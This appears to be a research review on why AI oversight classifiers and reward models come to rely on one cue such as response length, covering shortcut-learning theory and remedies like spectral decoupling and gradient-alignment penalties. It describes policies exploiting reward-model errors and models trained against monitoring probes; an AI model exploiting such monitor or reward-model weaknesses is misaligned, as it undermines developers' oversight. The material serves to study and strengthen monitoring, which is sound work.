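# Training oversight classifiers and reward models to use many features instead of one

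## How a classifier comes to depend on one cue

An oversight classifier, or monitor, labels another AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states as acceptable or not. A reward model learns from human preferences to score responses, and developers use its score to train a language model or to select among its outputs. Both learn from labeled examples in which several properties usually predict the label, and both often come to rely on one of those properties, typically the easiest to learn. Research, most of it since 2020, tries to prevent this by adding to training penalties that make models sensitive to different features, penalties that spread a model's attention, and methods that force several models to disagree.

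Response length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public datasets of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. In all three, the preferred answer is more often the longer one, so always picking the longer answer beats chance. The reward models, built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, did better than this rule, though by less than six points on one dataset.

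| Dataset | Source of the labels | "Longer is better" agrees with label | Reward model agrees with label | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Synthetic, from contrasting prompts | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The last column gives the average correlation between length and score across eight responses to the same prompt. It is high for every dataset, including WebGPT, where length predicts the label poorly. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the gap between the two scores in each training pair, which stayed near zero for most pairs. People had preferred the longer answer in most of the pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter answer in most of those it got confidently wrong.

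These models are small by current standards, but the pattern in the data persists. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that chosen responses are generally longer in 14 commonly used preference datasets, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) finds that length was more strongly associated with people's choices than any other response feature it measured. The strength of the cue varies a good deal, though. In the data behind *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), people preferred the longer reply in only 52.9% of pairs. Length can also be relevant, since a longer answer may contain more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore sets a narrower target than indifference to length, which is that the longer of two equally correct answers should not score higher because of its length.

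### How monitors and reward models learn, and what they face in use

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two main forms of monitor. A text monitor is a second language model that processes the monitored model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that processes the monitored model's internal activations. The monitored model computes those activations anyway, so running a probe takes little extra compute.

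*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trains a probe. The researchers run labeled prompts through the deployed model, collect the activations from a middle layer, and fit the probe to minimize cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probe puts less probability on the correct label. In use, a score above a chosen threshold triggers a safeguard. The labels don't have to come from people. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe entirely on labels from a language-model judge, so the probe can learn any quirk of the judge.

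Developers now use such classifiers to monitor the most capable models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block suspected cyber misuse, after which a weaker model handles the request. Anthropic concedes that the classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's reasoning and actions and halts activity that may be unauthorized.

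A reward model learns from comparisons. Each example holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The reward model $r$ gives each response a number, and training minimizes the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first response. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default for reward modeling from pairwise preferences. The score is called a "reward", but according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it represents only whatever aspects of a response the annotators were using, on the kinds of responses they saw.

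Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, they sample n responses and keep the one that scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

The data a monitor sees shift as conversations get longer, users change their habits, and new attacks appear. The data a reward model sees also shift, partly because the policy is optimized against it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the relation between policy and reward model "semi-adversarial", because the policy can earn a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Best-of-n sampling can exploit these errors without any training. If each score is true quality plus an error, the top-scoring response out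 of n ranks first partly because of its quality and partly because its error raised its score. A larger n selects more strongly for both. If the errors grow with length, selection favors longer responses.

The roles of oversight classifiers and reward models overlap somewhat. Human users also search for inputs that a monitor misses, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a developer who trained a language model to lower a probe's score would be using the probe as a reward model. Alfano and colleagues leave open what would happen to their probe if a model were trained against it in this way.

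### Cues, shortcuts and underspecification

A cue is any property of the input that predicts the label, whether or not anyone intended it to. Correctness and length are both cues to human preference. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A spurious cue, or shortcut, predicts the label in training but not after a distribution shift. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on the shift, so people can reasonably disagree about whether length is spurious.

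*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of this idea and illustrates it with a toy problem. A small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved.

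Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets. Of the rules that fit the training data, some also succeed on a held-out test, which uses fresh examples drawn at random from the same source. A smaller set of those also works on data that differ systematically from the training data, and the intended rule belongs to this set. Shortcuts are rules that pass the held-out test but fail on the systematically different data. One of their real cases is uncomfortably close to monitoring. A classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital took the scan, for instance from a metal token in the image, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

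Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization) does not prevent a classifier from depending on one cue. It minimizes average error on the training set with no added penalty, so it does not favor a rule that uses many features over a rule that uses one if both have the same error. Which rule the network learns often depends on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to use the simplest predictive cue and ignore others.

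In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on a held-out test from the training source. Those models can still behave very differently on data from other sources, and a choice as arbitrary as the random seed may determine which one a developer gets.

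They separate this from what they call structural failure, where the spurious cue improves accuracy on the training source. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink around lesions doctors had already judged suspicious. The ink carried information that the image alone might lack, so the most accurate model for that dataset had to use it, and retraining with another seed would reproduce the defect. With underspecification, by contrast, a good model exists among the equally accurate ones, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

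Length bias may or may not be structural, depending on why raters prefer longer answers. If they reward padding for its own sake, the bias is structural, because a reward model that scores padding higher predicts their labels better. If length merely accompanies the qualities raters care about, a model that used those qualities would fit the labels as well or better.

Underspecification is most severe under complete correlation, where two cues agree on every training example. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with incomplete correlation, where at least a few labeled examples break the pattern and a method can give them extra weight. Complete correlation provides no such examples, and more data of the same kind would not help.

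Recent data can lean in this direction. For Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, a language model wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and quality turned out to be strongly correlated with length. Suppose somebody trained a reward model with such levels as the labels, on data where the longer document was the better one in 99 pairs out of 100. A rule that reads only length and gives the longer document a fixed advantage, sized as well as possible, reaches an average loss of

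$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs in which the longer document is the better one. For $p=0.99$ that is 0.056, against 0.693 for coin-flipping. Legal reasoning, precision and judgment together could lower the loss by at most another 0.056. Yang and colleagues add a caution of their own: careful legal work covers more edge cases, so part of the correlation may be inherent in quality.

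The same arithmetic makes the WebGPT result more surprising. There $p$ is 0.557 and the length rule lowers the loss only to 0.687, a gain of about one percent, yet the scores followed length closely. A weak cue can dominate when the alternatives are harder to learn from the available examples, which is roughly how Singhal and colleagues interpret their results.

### Three aims that papers often run together

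A developer worried about dependence on one cue might want a reward model that responds to correctness, relevance and tone as well as length, so that losing one cue would degrade its judgments without reversing them. Penalties that spread attention are meant to achieve this. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, gives varying weights to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and attention entropy measures how evenly it distributes those weights. Raising the entropy makes the model draw on more of the text, but not necessarily on more cues, since it could attend to every token equally and still compute little more than the number of tokens. Even if the penalty did make the model use many cues, the spurious cue would still be one of them.

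Other methods train a set of models that each use a different cue. All of these models, called hypotheses in the literature, fit the training labels. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, group the methods by where they make the models differ. Gradient-alignment penalties discourage two models from having input gradients that point the same way on the training examples. The input gradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input, and it shows what the output is locally sensitive to. Other methods, including DivDis, D-BAT and the ACE method of Daniels and colleagues, use extra unlabeled examples on which the cues point to different labels, and push the models towards different predictions on those examples.

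Each model in such a set may rely on as few features as the model that ordinary training would have produced, but the hope is that one of them relies on the right ones. Someone must then identify that model, for example by using a few labeled examples from the new data. Benoit and colleagues point out that this selection step cannot help if none of the models learned the right hypothesis.

Reward-model ensembles are a more loosely related method. A developer combines the outputs of several reward models, for example by taking their mean or median score. In the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues, the members differ only in their random seeds. Training does not push them to differ, and no one selects a single best member. Averaging helps to the extent that members err on different responses, but it cannot remove an error that all of them make on the same response.

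A model can also learn to use only the right cue. Most people want this from a monitor, but when the cues are completely correlated, the labels alone are not enough to produce it. Other information is needed, usually from a person who names the cue to suppress. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, observe that most earlier work on reward models penalizes or controls particular artifacts, such as length or an agreeable tone. *DynaCF* (2026) likewise notes that many remedies depend on shortcuts defined in advance. Such remedies offer little protection against a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Forced disagreement can also produce a model that uses only the right cue, if the selection stage works.

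### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can explain why gradient training drops a useful cue and when a penalty would prevent this. The proofs usually concern networks much simpler than a language model, so they suggest mechanisms to look for in more complex networks.

In an experiment with planted cues, the researcher builds training data in which either of two cues predicts the label. Benoit and colleagues use images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph, with every 0 beside a car and every 1 beside a truck. Because the researcher knows both cues, they can tell which one each model uses by testing it on images that break the pairing. No other kind of evidence identifies the cue as clearly. The weakness of these experiments is that they use two known, separable cues, while real preference data contain an unknown number of cues that overlap.

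Stress tests evaluate a finished model on inputs designed to expose a bad rule. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types. A stratified test compares a reward model's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better with its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. It can only find failures related to a property that someone recorded. A shifted test measures average accuracy on a new source of data, which can show that something broke but not what. A contrastive test changes one example and checks how the output changes, for instance by padding a wrong answer without correcting it. Yang and colleagues ran a related test on human judges, regenerating the weaker document to reverse which of the two was longer. When any of these tests is repeated over several random seeds, a similar drop in every run suggests structural failure, while a wide spread between runs suggests underspecification.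 Researchers can also stress-test a training method by changing the unlabeled data or the architecture and checking whether the benefit remains.

Trials on text test whether a penalty helps language models at all, which matters because much of the early work used small image classifiers. Higher accuracy on text that differs from the training data does not by itself show that the model uses more cues.

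Tests under optimization use a reward model's score to select or train responses, then judge the results by another standard. They can reveal errors that no fixed test set contains, because the optimized responses did not exist when the test set was built. The difficulty is that the other standard is often another model. Eisenstein and colleagues worried that their larger evaluator, trained on the same preferences, might share the errors of the models it judged, so they added a second evaluator that was not trained on those preferences. Singhal and colleagues warned that their simulated judges might also favor length.

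Audits of monitors come closest to actual use. Kramár and colleagues, for example, drew all their test sets from distributions that differ from the training data, and kept some kinds of input, such as long documents and known jailbreaks, out of training entirely. Such an audit can show that a probe fails on a given kind of traffic, but learning whether a penalty would have prevented the failure requires training a second probe with the penalty and repeating the audit.

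## Theory: why training neglects features that predict equally well

The WebGPT reward models followed length closely even though better cues would have lowered their loss, so the loss function alone cannot explain their behavior. Part of the explanation must lie in how gradient descent finds a solution. Most of the theory on this dates from 2018 to 2023 and concerns small networks and small images. Researchers agree that an easy cue can keep a network from learning the others, but they disagree about why. The disagreement matters because each penalty targets a particular cause.

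### The simplest cue wins

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed to form the best decision boundary that uses that feature alone. If every positive example has a value above 0.1 and every negative example a value below −0.1, one piece is enough. In a "5-slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along the line, so the boundary needs four pieces. Both features determine the label perfectly, but the first is simpler.

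Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one linear feature and many 5-slab features. They then shuffled the values of some features across examples, which breaks the link between those features and the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once did not change the classifications, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained on data without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the slab features.

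Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a linear feature that was 95% predictive and 7-slab features that were 100% predictive. The networks still used only the linear feature and reached only about 95% test accuracy. Similarly, on digit-and-vehicle images like those of Benoit and colleagues, the networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%.

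Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more general version for very wide networks with one hidden layer, assuming that features are independent of each other given the label. If exactly one feature linearly separates the classes, then under some technical conditions training converges to a network that uses only that feature, however many other predictive features there are. On real photographs, they found that trained networks depended on a small part of the input space, and that a second network could classify well from the rest.

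It is hard to say how many linear pieces a cue such as correctness would need, though length is presumably simpler. This definition of simplicity works best on datasets designed around it.

### Ease of extraction competes with predictiveness

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built synthetic data with two cues and varied these properties independently, making a cue more available by scaling it up or less available by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions. They compared how much a network relied on each cue with how much the statistically optimal classifier would.

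In one setting, one cue was right 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the less accurate cue was 64 times larger in scale. Networks relied on the larger cue more than the optimal classifier did, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Similarly, in images of a colored circle and a colored square, a standard image network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, even if its color was less predictive. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its color made networks better at classifying birds whose background didn't match their habitat.

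In these terms, length in the WebGPT data has low predictivity but probably very high availability, though Hermann and colleagues did not study text.

They also found almost no such bias in linear networks and proved that there is none, assuming examples vary little within each class. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, consider that kind of assumption risky because real examples are scattered. When they dropped it, they found a preference in linear networks too.

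One analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as a linear function of its parameters. The kernel splits what the network learns into separate directions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. For squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the remaining error in direction $i$ shrinks like $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ over training time $t$, so the network learns directions with large eigenvalues first. Lim and colleagues showed that when most examples cluster around a shortcut, the shortcut gets a large eigenvalue.

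The preference also remains after training has converged. Suppose the examples form clusters whose centers are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, with variance $\sigma^2$ within each cluster. The trained linear network gives a cluster that holds a share $\pi$ of the data a weight of size

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}.$$

Suppose a cluster with the shortcut holds 45% of the data and a cluster without it holds 5%. When the variance within clusters is $\sigma^2=0.001$, their weights are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.980. When $\sigma^2=0.1$, the weights are 0.82 and 0.33. More scatter within clusters therefore gives the common pattern more influence on the final decision relative to the rare one.

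### Gradient starvation, step by step

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, which follows from the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. The Bradley–Terry loss for reward models has the same form but uses the difference between two scores instead of a single score.

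Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model compute a logit $f$, the raw score that the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. The loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. Write $m=yf$ for the margin, which is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. If the logit is a weighted sum of features, $f=\sum_j w_jx_j$, one step of gradient descent on this example changes each weight in proportion to

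$$\sigma(-m)\,y\,x_j .$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong label, and it is the same for every feature. Once any feature has made the model confident in the correct label for an example, the model learns almost nothing from that example about the other features.

Suppose two features both always predict the label $y$ correctly. The strong one equals $3y$ and the weak one equals $y$. If both weights start at zero, the strong feature's weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight moves the logit three times as far. The strong feature therefore supplies nine tenths of the logit throughout training.

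| Confidence in the correct label | Margin | Gradient on the weak feature | Weight of the weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.69 |

If the weak feature were the only one in the data, its weight would have to reach 4.6 for the model to be 99% confident. With the strong feature also present, the weak feature's weight is only 0.46 when the model reaches that confidence, and its gradient has fallen fiftyfold. Training longer hardly helps. In the time the weight would take to reach 4.6 if the weak feature were alone, it reaches about 0.69 with the strong feature present.

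This becomes a problem when the data shift. If the strong feature is missing, the model that was 99% confident gives the correct label a probability of 61%. If the strong feature reverses, that probability falls to 2.5%, even though the weak feature is still as reliable as before.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a bound for a different case, where one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some. If the second feature appears in a tenth of the examples, and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the network's confidence on an example with only the second feature is at most 72%. They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening every dog photograph and darkening every cat photograph. The network scored 100% on new photographs altered the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

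*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves, using the tangent-kernel approximation, that this happens with cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and their learning is slightly coupled. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability, so the theory can't be used to tell which of the two caused the starvation.

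### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose is a small change to the loss. Weight decay, a common penalty, discourages large weights. Spectral decoupling instead discourages large logits:

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_if_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f_i^2 .$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On each example, the cross-entropy term pushes the margin up with force $\sigma(-m)$ and the penalty pushes it down with force $\lambda m$. The forces balance where $\sigma(-m)=\lambda m$, and increasing the margin beyond that point raises the loss. For $\lambda=0.1$, the balance is at a margin of about 1.63, or 84% confidence.

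To see how this helps other features, suppose the strong feature is right on nine examples in ten and wrong on the tenth, while the weak feature is always right. When right, the strong feature adds $s$ to the margin and the weak feature adds $w$. The margin is then $w+s$ on the nine ordinary examples and $w-s$ on the exception. Both margins can equal 1.63 only if $s=0$ and $w=1.63$. A model that relies on the strong feature is too confident on the ordinary examples and not confident enough on the exception, and correcting both errors shifts the model towards the weak feature.

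With only these two features, ordinary training would eventually reach the same result, though slowly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding noise features can prevent this. Its linear model had a perfect feature, a shortcut that was ten times larger and right 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorized the exceptions by their noise features.

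Puli and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy's tendency to find the maximum-margin solution, which achieves a given smallest margin with the smallest weights. Using a large shortcut and a little noise takes less weight than using the perfect feature. They proved that in their setup, with fewer features than examples, a model with the same margin on every example must use the perfect feature alone. They think spectral decoupling works because it pushes margins towards equality. They point out that this penalty works on their linear example even though the example violates an assumption of the starvation theory.

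Lim and colleagues dispute that this is the whole cause. In their linear analysis, scatter within clusters can let a shortcut dominate the decision even after a penalty has controlled the margins. The mechanism is therefore unsettled, and equal margins don't guarantee that a model avoids shortcuts.

### What the penalty achieved in experiments

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, where a network must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Color matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. Random errors in the labels limited any shape-based classifier to 75% accuracy. A network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test images, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on gray images.

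The network still used color. On images with the digits erased and the colors reversed, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it was much less certain of those answers, so when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the color. This is the clearest case in this literature of a penalty making a network use several cues without discarding the spurious one. The researchers chose the penalty's settings using the test data, as was customary for this benchmark, and they caution that such data would not normally be available.

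The other main test used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with hair color as the label. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on blond men rose from 40.4% with ordinary training to 83.2% with spectral decoupling, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This test required a more elaborate penalty, which pulls the logits towards a chosen value instead of zero and has two settings to tune for each class.

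Puli and colleagues repeated the comparison, tuning ordinary training more carefully and adding a text dataset, CivilComments. The task in CivilComments is to label online comments as toxic or not, which is close to what an oversight classifier does. Mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with toxicity in this dataset. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst group, the combination of label and cue where it is least accurate.

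| Dataset | Ordinary training, tuned with group labels | Spectral decoupling, tuned with group labels | Ordinary training, tuned without them | Spectral decoupling, tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

The gain on CelebA shrinks from 43 points to 9 or 13, which suggests that much of the original difference came from a weak baseline. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved the result of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Still, a gain of 7 to 13 points on all three datasets, including text, is useful for a penalty that takes almost no compute. Each figure averages only two training runs.

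Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) ran the best test of spectral decoupling outside the usual benchmarks in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*. They trained networks to detect prostate cancer in tissue images from a Helsinki hospital and compared spectral decoupling with weight decay. In the first experiment, they created a shortcut by cutting small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, every cancerous image had the squares and no benign image did. Accuracy was 75.2% with weight decay and 83.7% with spectral decoupling, compared with 87.5% for networks trained without the false correlation.

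The simple form of the penalty did not help, and the elaborate form helped only after extensive tuning on the test set. Small changes to the elaborate form's settings removed much of the benefit.

Pohjonen and colleagues got more encouraging results on naturally shifted data, using the simple penalty and tuning it on separate validation data. They evaluated the networks on four sets of tissue images, each further from the training data than the last. Spectral decoupling improved accuracy by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points. The largest gain came on images from a different medical center, where tissue staining differed.

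A third experiment, on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, separates these two kinds of benefit. The researchers trained some networks on positive and negative cases from the same hospitals, and others after adding a large archive of negative cases from a single center, so that networks could largely predict the label by recognizing the source of an X-ray. On outside data, the enlarged training set lowered the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, by almost 0.07 with either penalty. Spectral decoupling scored higher throughout, but it did nothing to prevent networks from using the new shortcut. Pohjonen and colleagues attribute its advantage to general robustness and recommend removing obvious false correlations from the data first. The penalty also fails on collages of images whose cues agree completely, as the next section describes.

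### Why using many cues should help at all

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that spreading a model's reliance over many cues helps even if most of them are spurious, because different spurious cues tend to fail in different ways.

Their example has three classes: camels, cows and dogs. In training, camels stand on sand and have brown fur, cows stand on grass and have dotted fur, and dogs are black and indoors. One model uses body shape and background, and another uses body shape and fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the first model's scores are 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel, and the second's are 0.4 for dog, 0 for cow and 0.6 for camel. Both models are wrong, but averaging their scores gives the right answer, with 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel. This works because body shape supports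 dog in both models, while the spurious features support a different wrong class in each.

Lin and colleagues prove a version of this for models that each use two reliable features and three spurious ones, with no features shared between models. After the shift, each spurious feature takes a random value with probability $p$. A single model then fails with probability $p^3/9$, because all three spurious features must indicate the same wrong class to outweigh the two reliable ones. The average of two models fails only if at least five of the six spurious features indicate the same wrong class. At $p=0.9$, the failure rate is 8.1% for one model and 2.7% for the average.

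Their general formula contains a term for shared features, and the gain from averaging two models disappears if both use the same spurious features. Their experiments were consistent with this. They attached 32 colored patches to each digit image, each of which predicted the digit perfectly in training, and trained two networks from different random starting points. At $p=0.7$ the networks scored about 71% and 72%, and their average scored 78.6%. At $p=0.9$ the average still beat the individual networks but scored only 29.3%. With a single color cue, averaging gained little because both networks had learned that cue. Shah and colleagues had also found that ensembling independently trained networks gained little, because all of the networks used the simplest feature.

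Oversight classifiers usually have only two labels, which removes part of the benefit. With two labels there is just one wrong answer, so wrong votes cannot scatter, and the average of two wrong scores is still wrong. What remains is majority voting. Suppose a cue gives the wrong answer after a shift with probability 0.3. A monitor that uses this cue alone fails 30% of the time. If it takes a majority vote of five such cues that break independently, it fails when three or more break:

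$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2+5(0.3)^4(0.7)+(0.3)^5\approx 0.163 .$$

That is about 16%. If the five cues always break together, the vote fails 30% of the time and the extra four contribute nothing.

Real cues probably fall in between. Suppose a common cause breaks all five cues with probability 0.2, and otherwise each breaks independently with probability 0.125. Each cue still fails 30% of the time, but the majority vote fails about 21% of the time, and adding more cues cannot bring that below 20%. Voting can also do worse than a single cue when each cue fails more than half the time. If five cues each fail independently with probability 0.6, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

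The number of features a model uses matters less than whether one change in the data can make several of them unreliable at once. Longer answers tend to contain more headings, hedges and detail, so using all three may give a reward model little extra protection against padding. Ensembles of reward models have the same problem when their members share errors.

### What the training data cannot settle

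Spectral decoupling needed exceptions to the correlation, both in the worked example above and in the experiments where it overcame a planted or known cue. In those experiments, some images had the "wrong" color and a few men were blond. Under complete correlation there are no exceptions. In the earlier example, where the strong feature was always $3y$ and the weak one always $y$, the penalty caps the margin but does not change the nine-to-one split, because every example pushes the two weights in the same proportion.

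A penalty can do more when the strength of each cue varies from example to example. Pezeshki and colleagues show a two-dimensional case in which ordinary training separates two classes using only the horizontal position, while training with the spectral decoupling penalty produces a curved boundary that also uses the vertical position. A model can therefore sometimes learn to use both cues without training examples in which they disagree, but this does not ensure that it favors the intended cue over the other.

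Two developers could have identical training sets in which cue A and cue B always agree, but one wants a monitor that tracks A and the other wants one that tracks B. Any training method, with any penalty computed from those data, would produce the same monitor for both. On a later input where the cues conflict, a monitor with only two possible labels must match either A or B. If it is right on 80% of such inputs for the first developer, it is right on 20% for the second, so no penalty can raise both figures above 50%.

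A penalty can still encode a guess about which cue is intended, for instance that it is the more complex one. That guess would have been good for the brightened dogs but would be bad if the simple cue were intended. Pezeshki and colleagues note that gradient starvation can protect a network from overfitting in such cases. They compare the general problem to learning chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can learn either the game or to follow the arrows, and without outside knowledge it will typically do the latter.

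One practical advantage of a model that uses both cues is that it can be unsure when they conflict. Shah and colleagues observed that networks relying on one simple feature stay highly confident even when several other predictive features contradict it. A monitor that is less confident on such inputs could pass them to a person, whose answer would show which cue to follow, which the training labels did not. Tuning a penalty on examples where the cues disagree supplies the same kind of information, which is one reason to discount results obtained by tuning on the test set.

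## Experiments with planted cues: penalties on gradient alignment

Penalizing several models for having aligned input gradients can push them towards different cues, so that someone can choose among the models later. No penalty can make a single model learn which of two completely correlated cues was intended.

"Gradient alignment" has a nearly opposite meaning in another line of research. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many models on one dataset and penalize alignment between their input gradients, which show what each model responds to. Fish and Fishr, two methods from 2021, instead train one model on data from several environments, such as different hospitals. They encourage the environments' weight gradients, which show how training would change the model's parameters, to match, so that the model relies only on features the environments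 share.

### How the penalty separates models

Teney and colleagues train classifiers $g_1,\dots,g_n$ in parallel, all with the same architecture and data, to minimize

$$\sum_i L(g_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h^k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h^k).$$

Here $L$ is the usual classification loss, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and $h^k$ is the feature vector of training example $k$, which can be raw pixels or the output of a shared network. The dot product is large when two classifiers respond strongly to the same changes in the features.

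A first-order Taylor expansion shows what the penalty does away from the training data. Near a training example $h^{\text{tr}}$,

$$g_i(h)\approx g_i(h^{\text{tr}})+(h-h^{\text{tr}})\cdot\nabla g_i(h^{\text{tr}}).$$

All the classifiers must fit the label, so the first term is about the same for each. The penalty makes their gradients differ, which changes the second term. The classifiers therefore agree on the training example and diverge as the input moves away from it.

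Suppose two cues, $a$ and $b$, both equal 1 on every positive training example and −1 on every negative one. Each model in the table scores 2 on the positive examples and −2 on the negative ones, so the models are indistinguishable on the training data.

| Scores of the two models | Dot product of gradients | Scores when $a=1$ and $b=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2a$ and $2a$ | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| $a+b$ and $a+b$ | 2 | 0 and 0 |
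| $2a$ and $2b$ | 0 | 2 and −2 |
| $3a-b$ and $3b-a$ | −6 | 4 and −4 |

A developer who wants a monitor that weighs both cues would choose $a+b$, which is undecided when the cues conflict. The penalty, however, is lower for two specialists. It is lower still for the last pair, even though each of those models treats one of the cues as evidence against the label it indicates. In practice, the classification loss and the limits of the network make such pairs less likely.

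An earlier version of the penalty avoids the problem. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018) penalizes the squared cosine of the angle between two input gradients. This penalty is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular, as they are for $2a$ and $2b$. Teney and colleagues learned of this work only after writing their paper. They had tried cosine distances and found them no better than the dot product, but a 2022 follow-up by Teney's group uses the squared cosine, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

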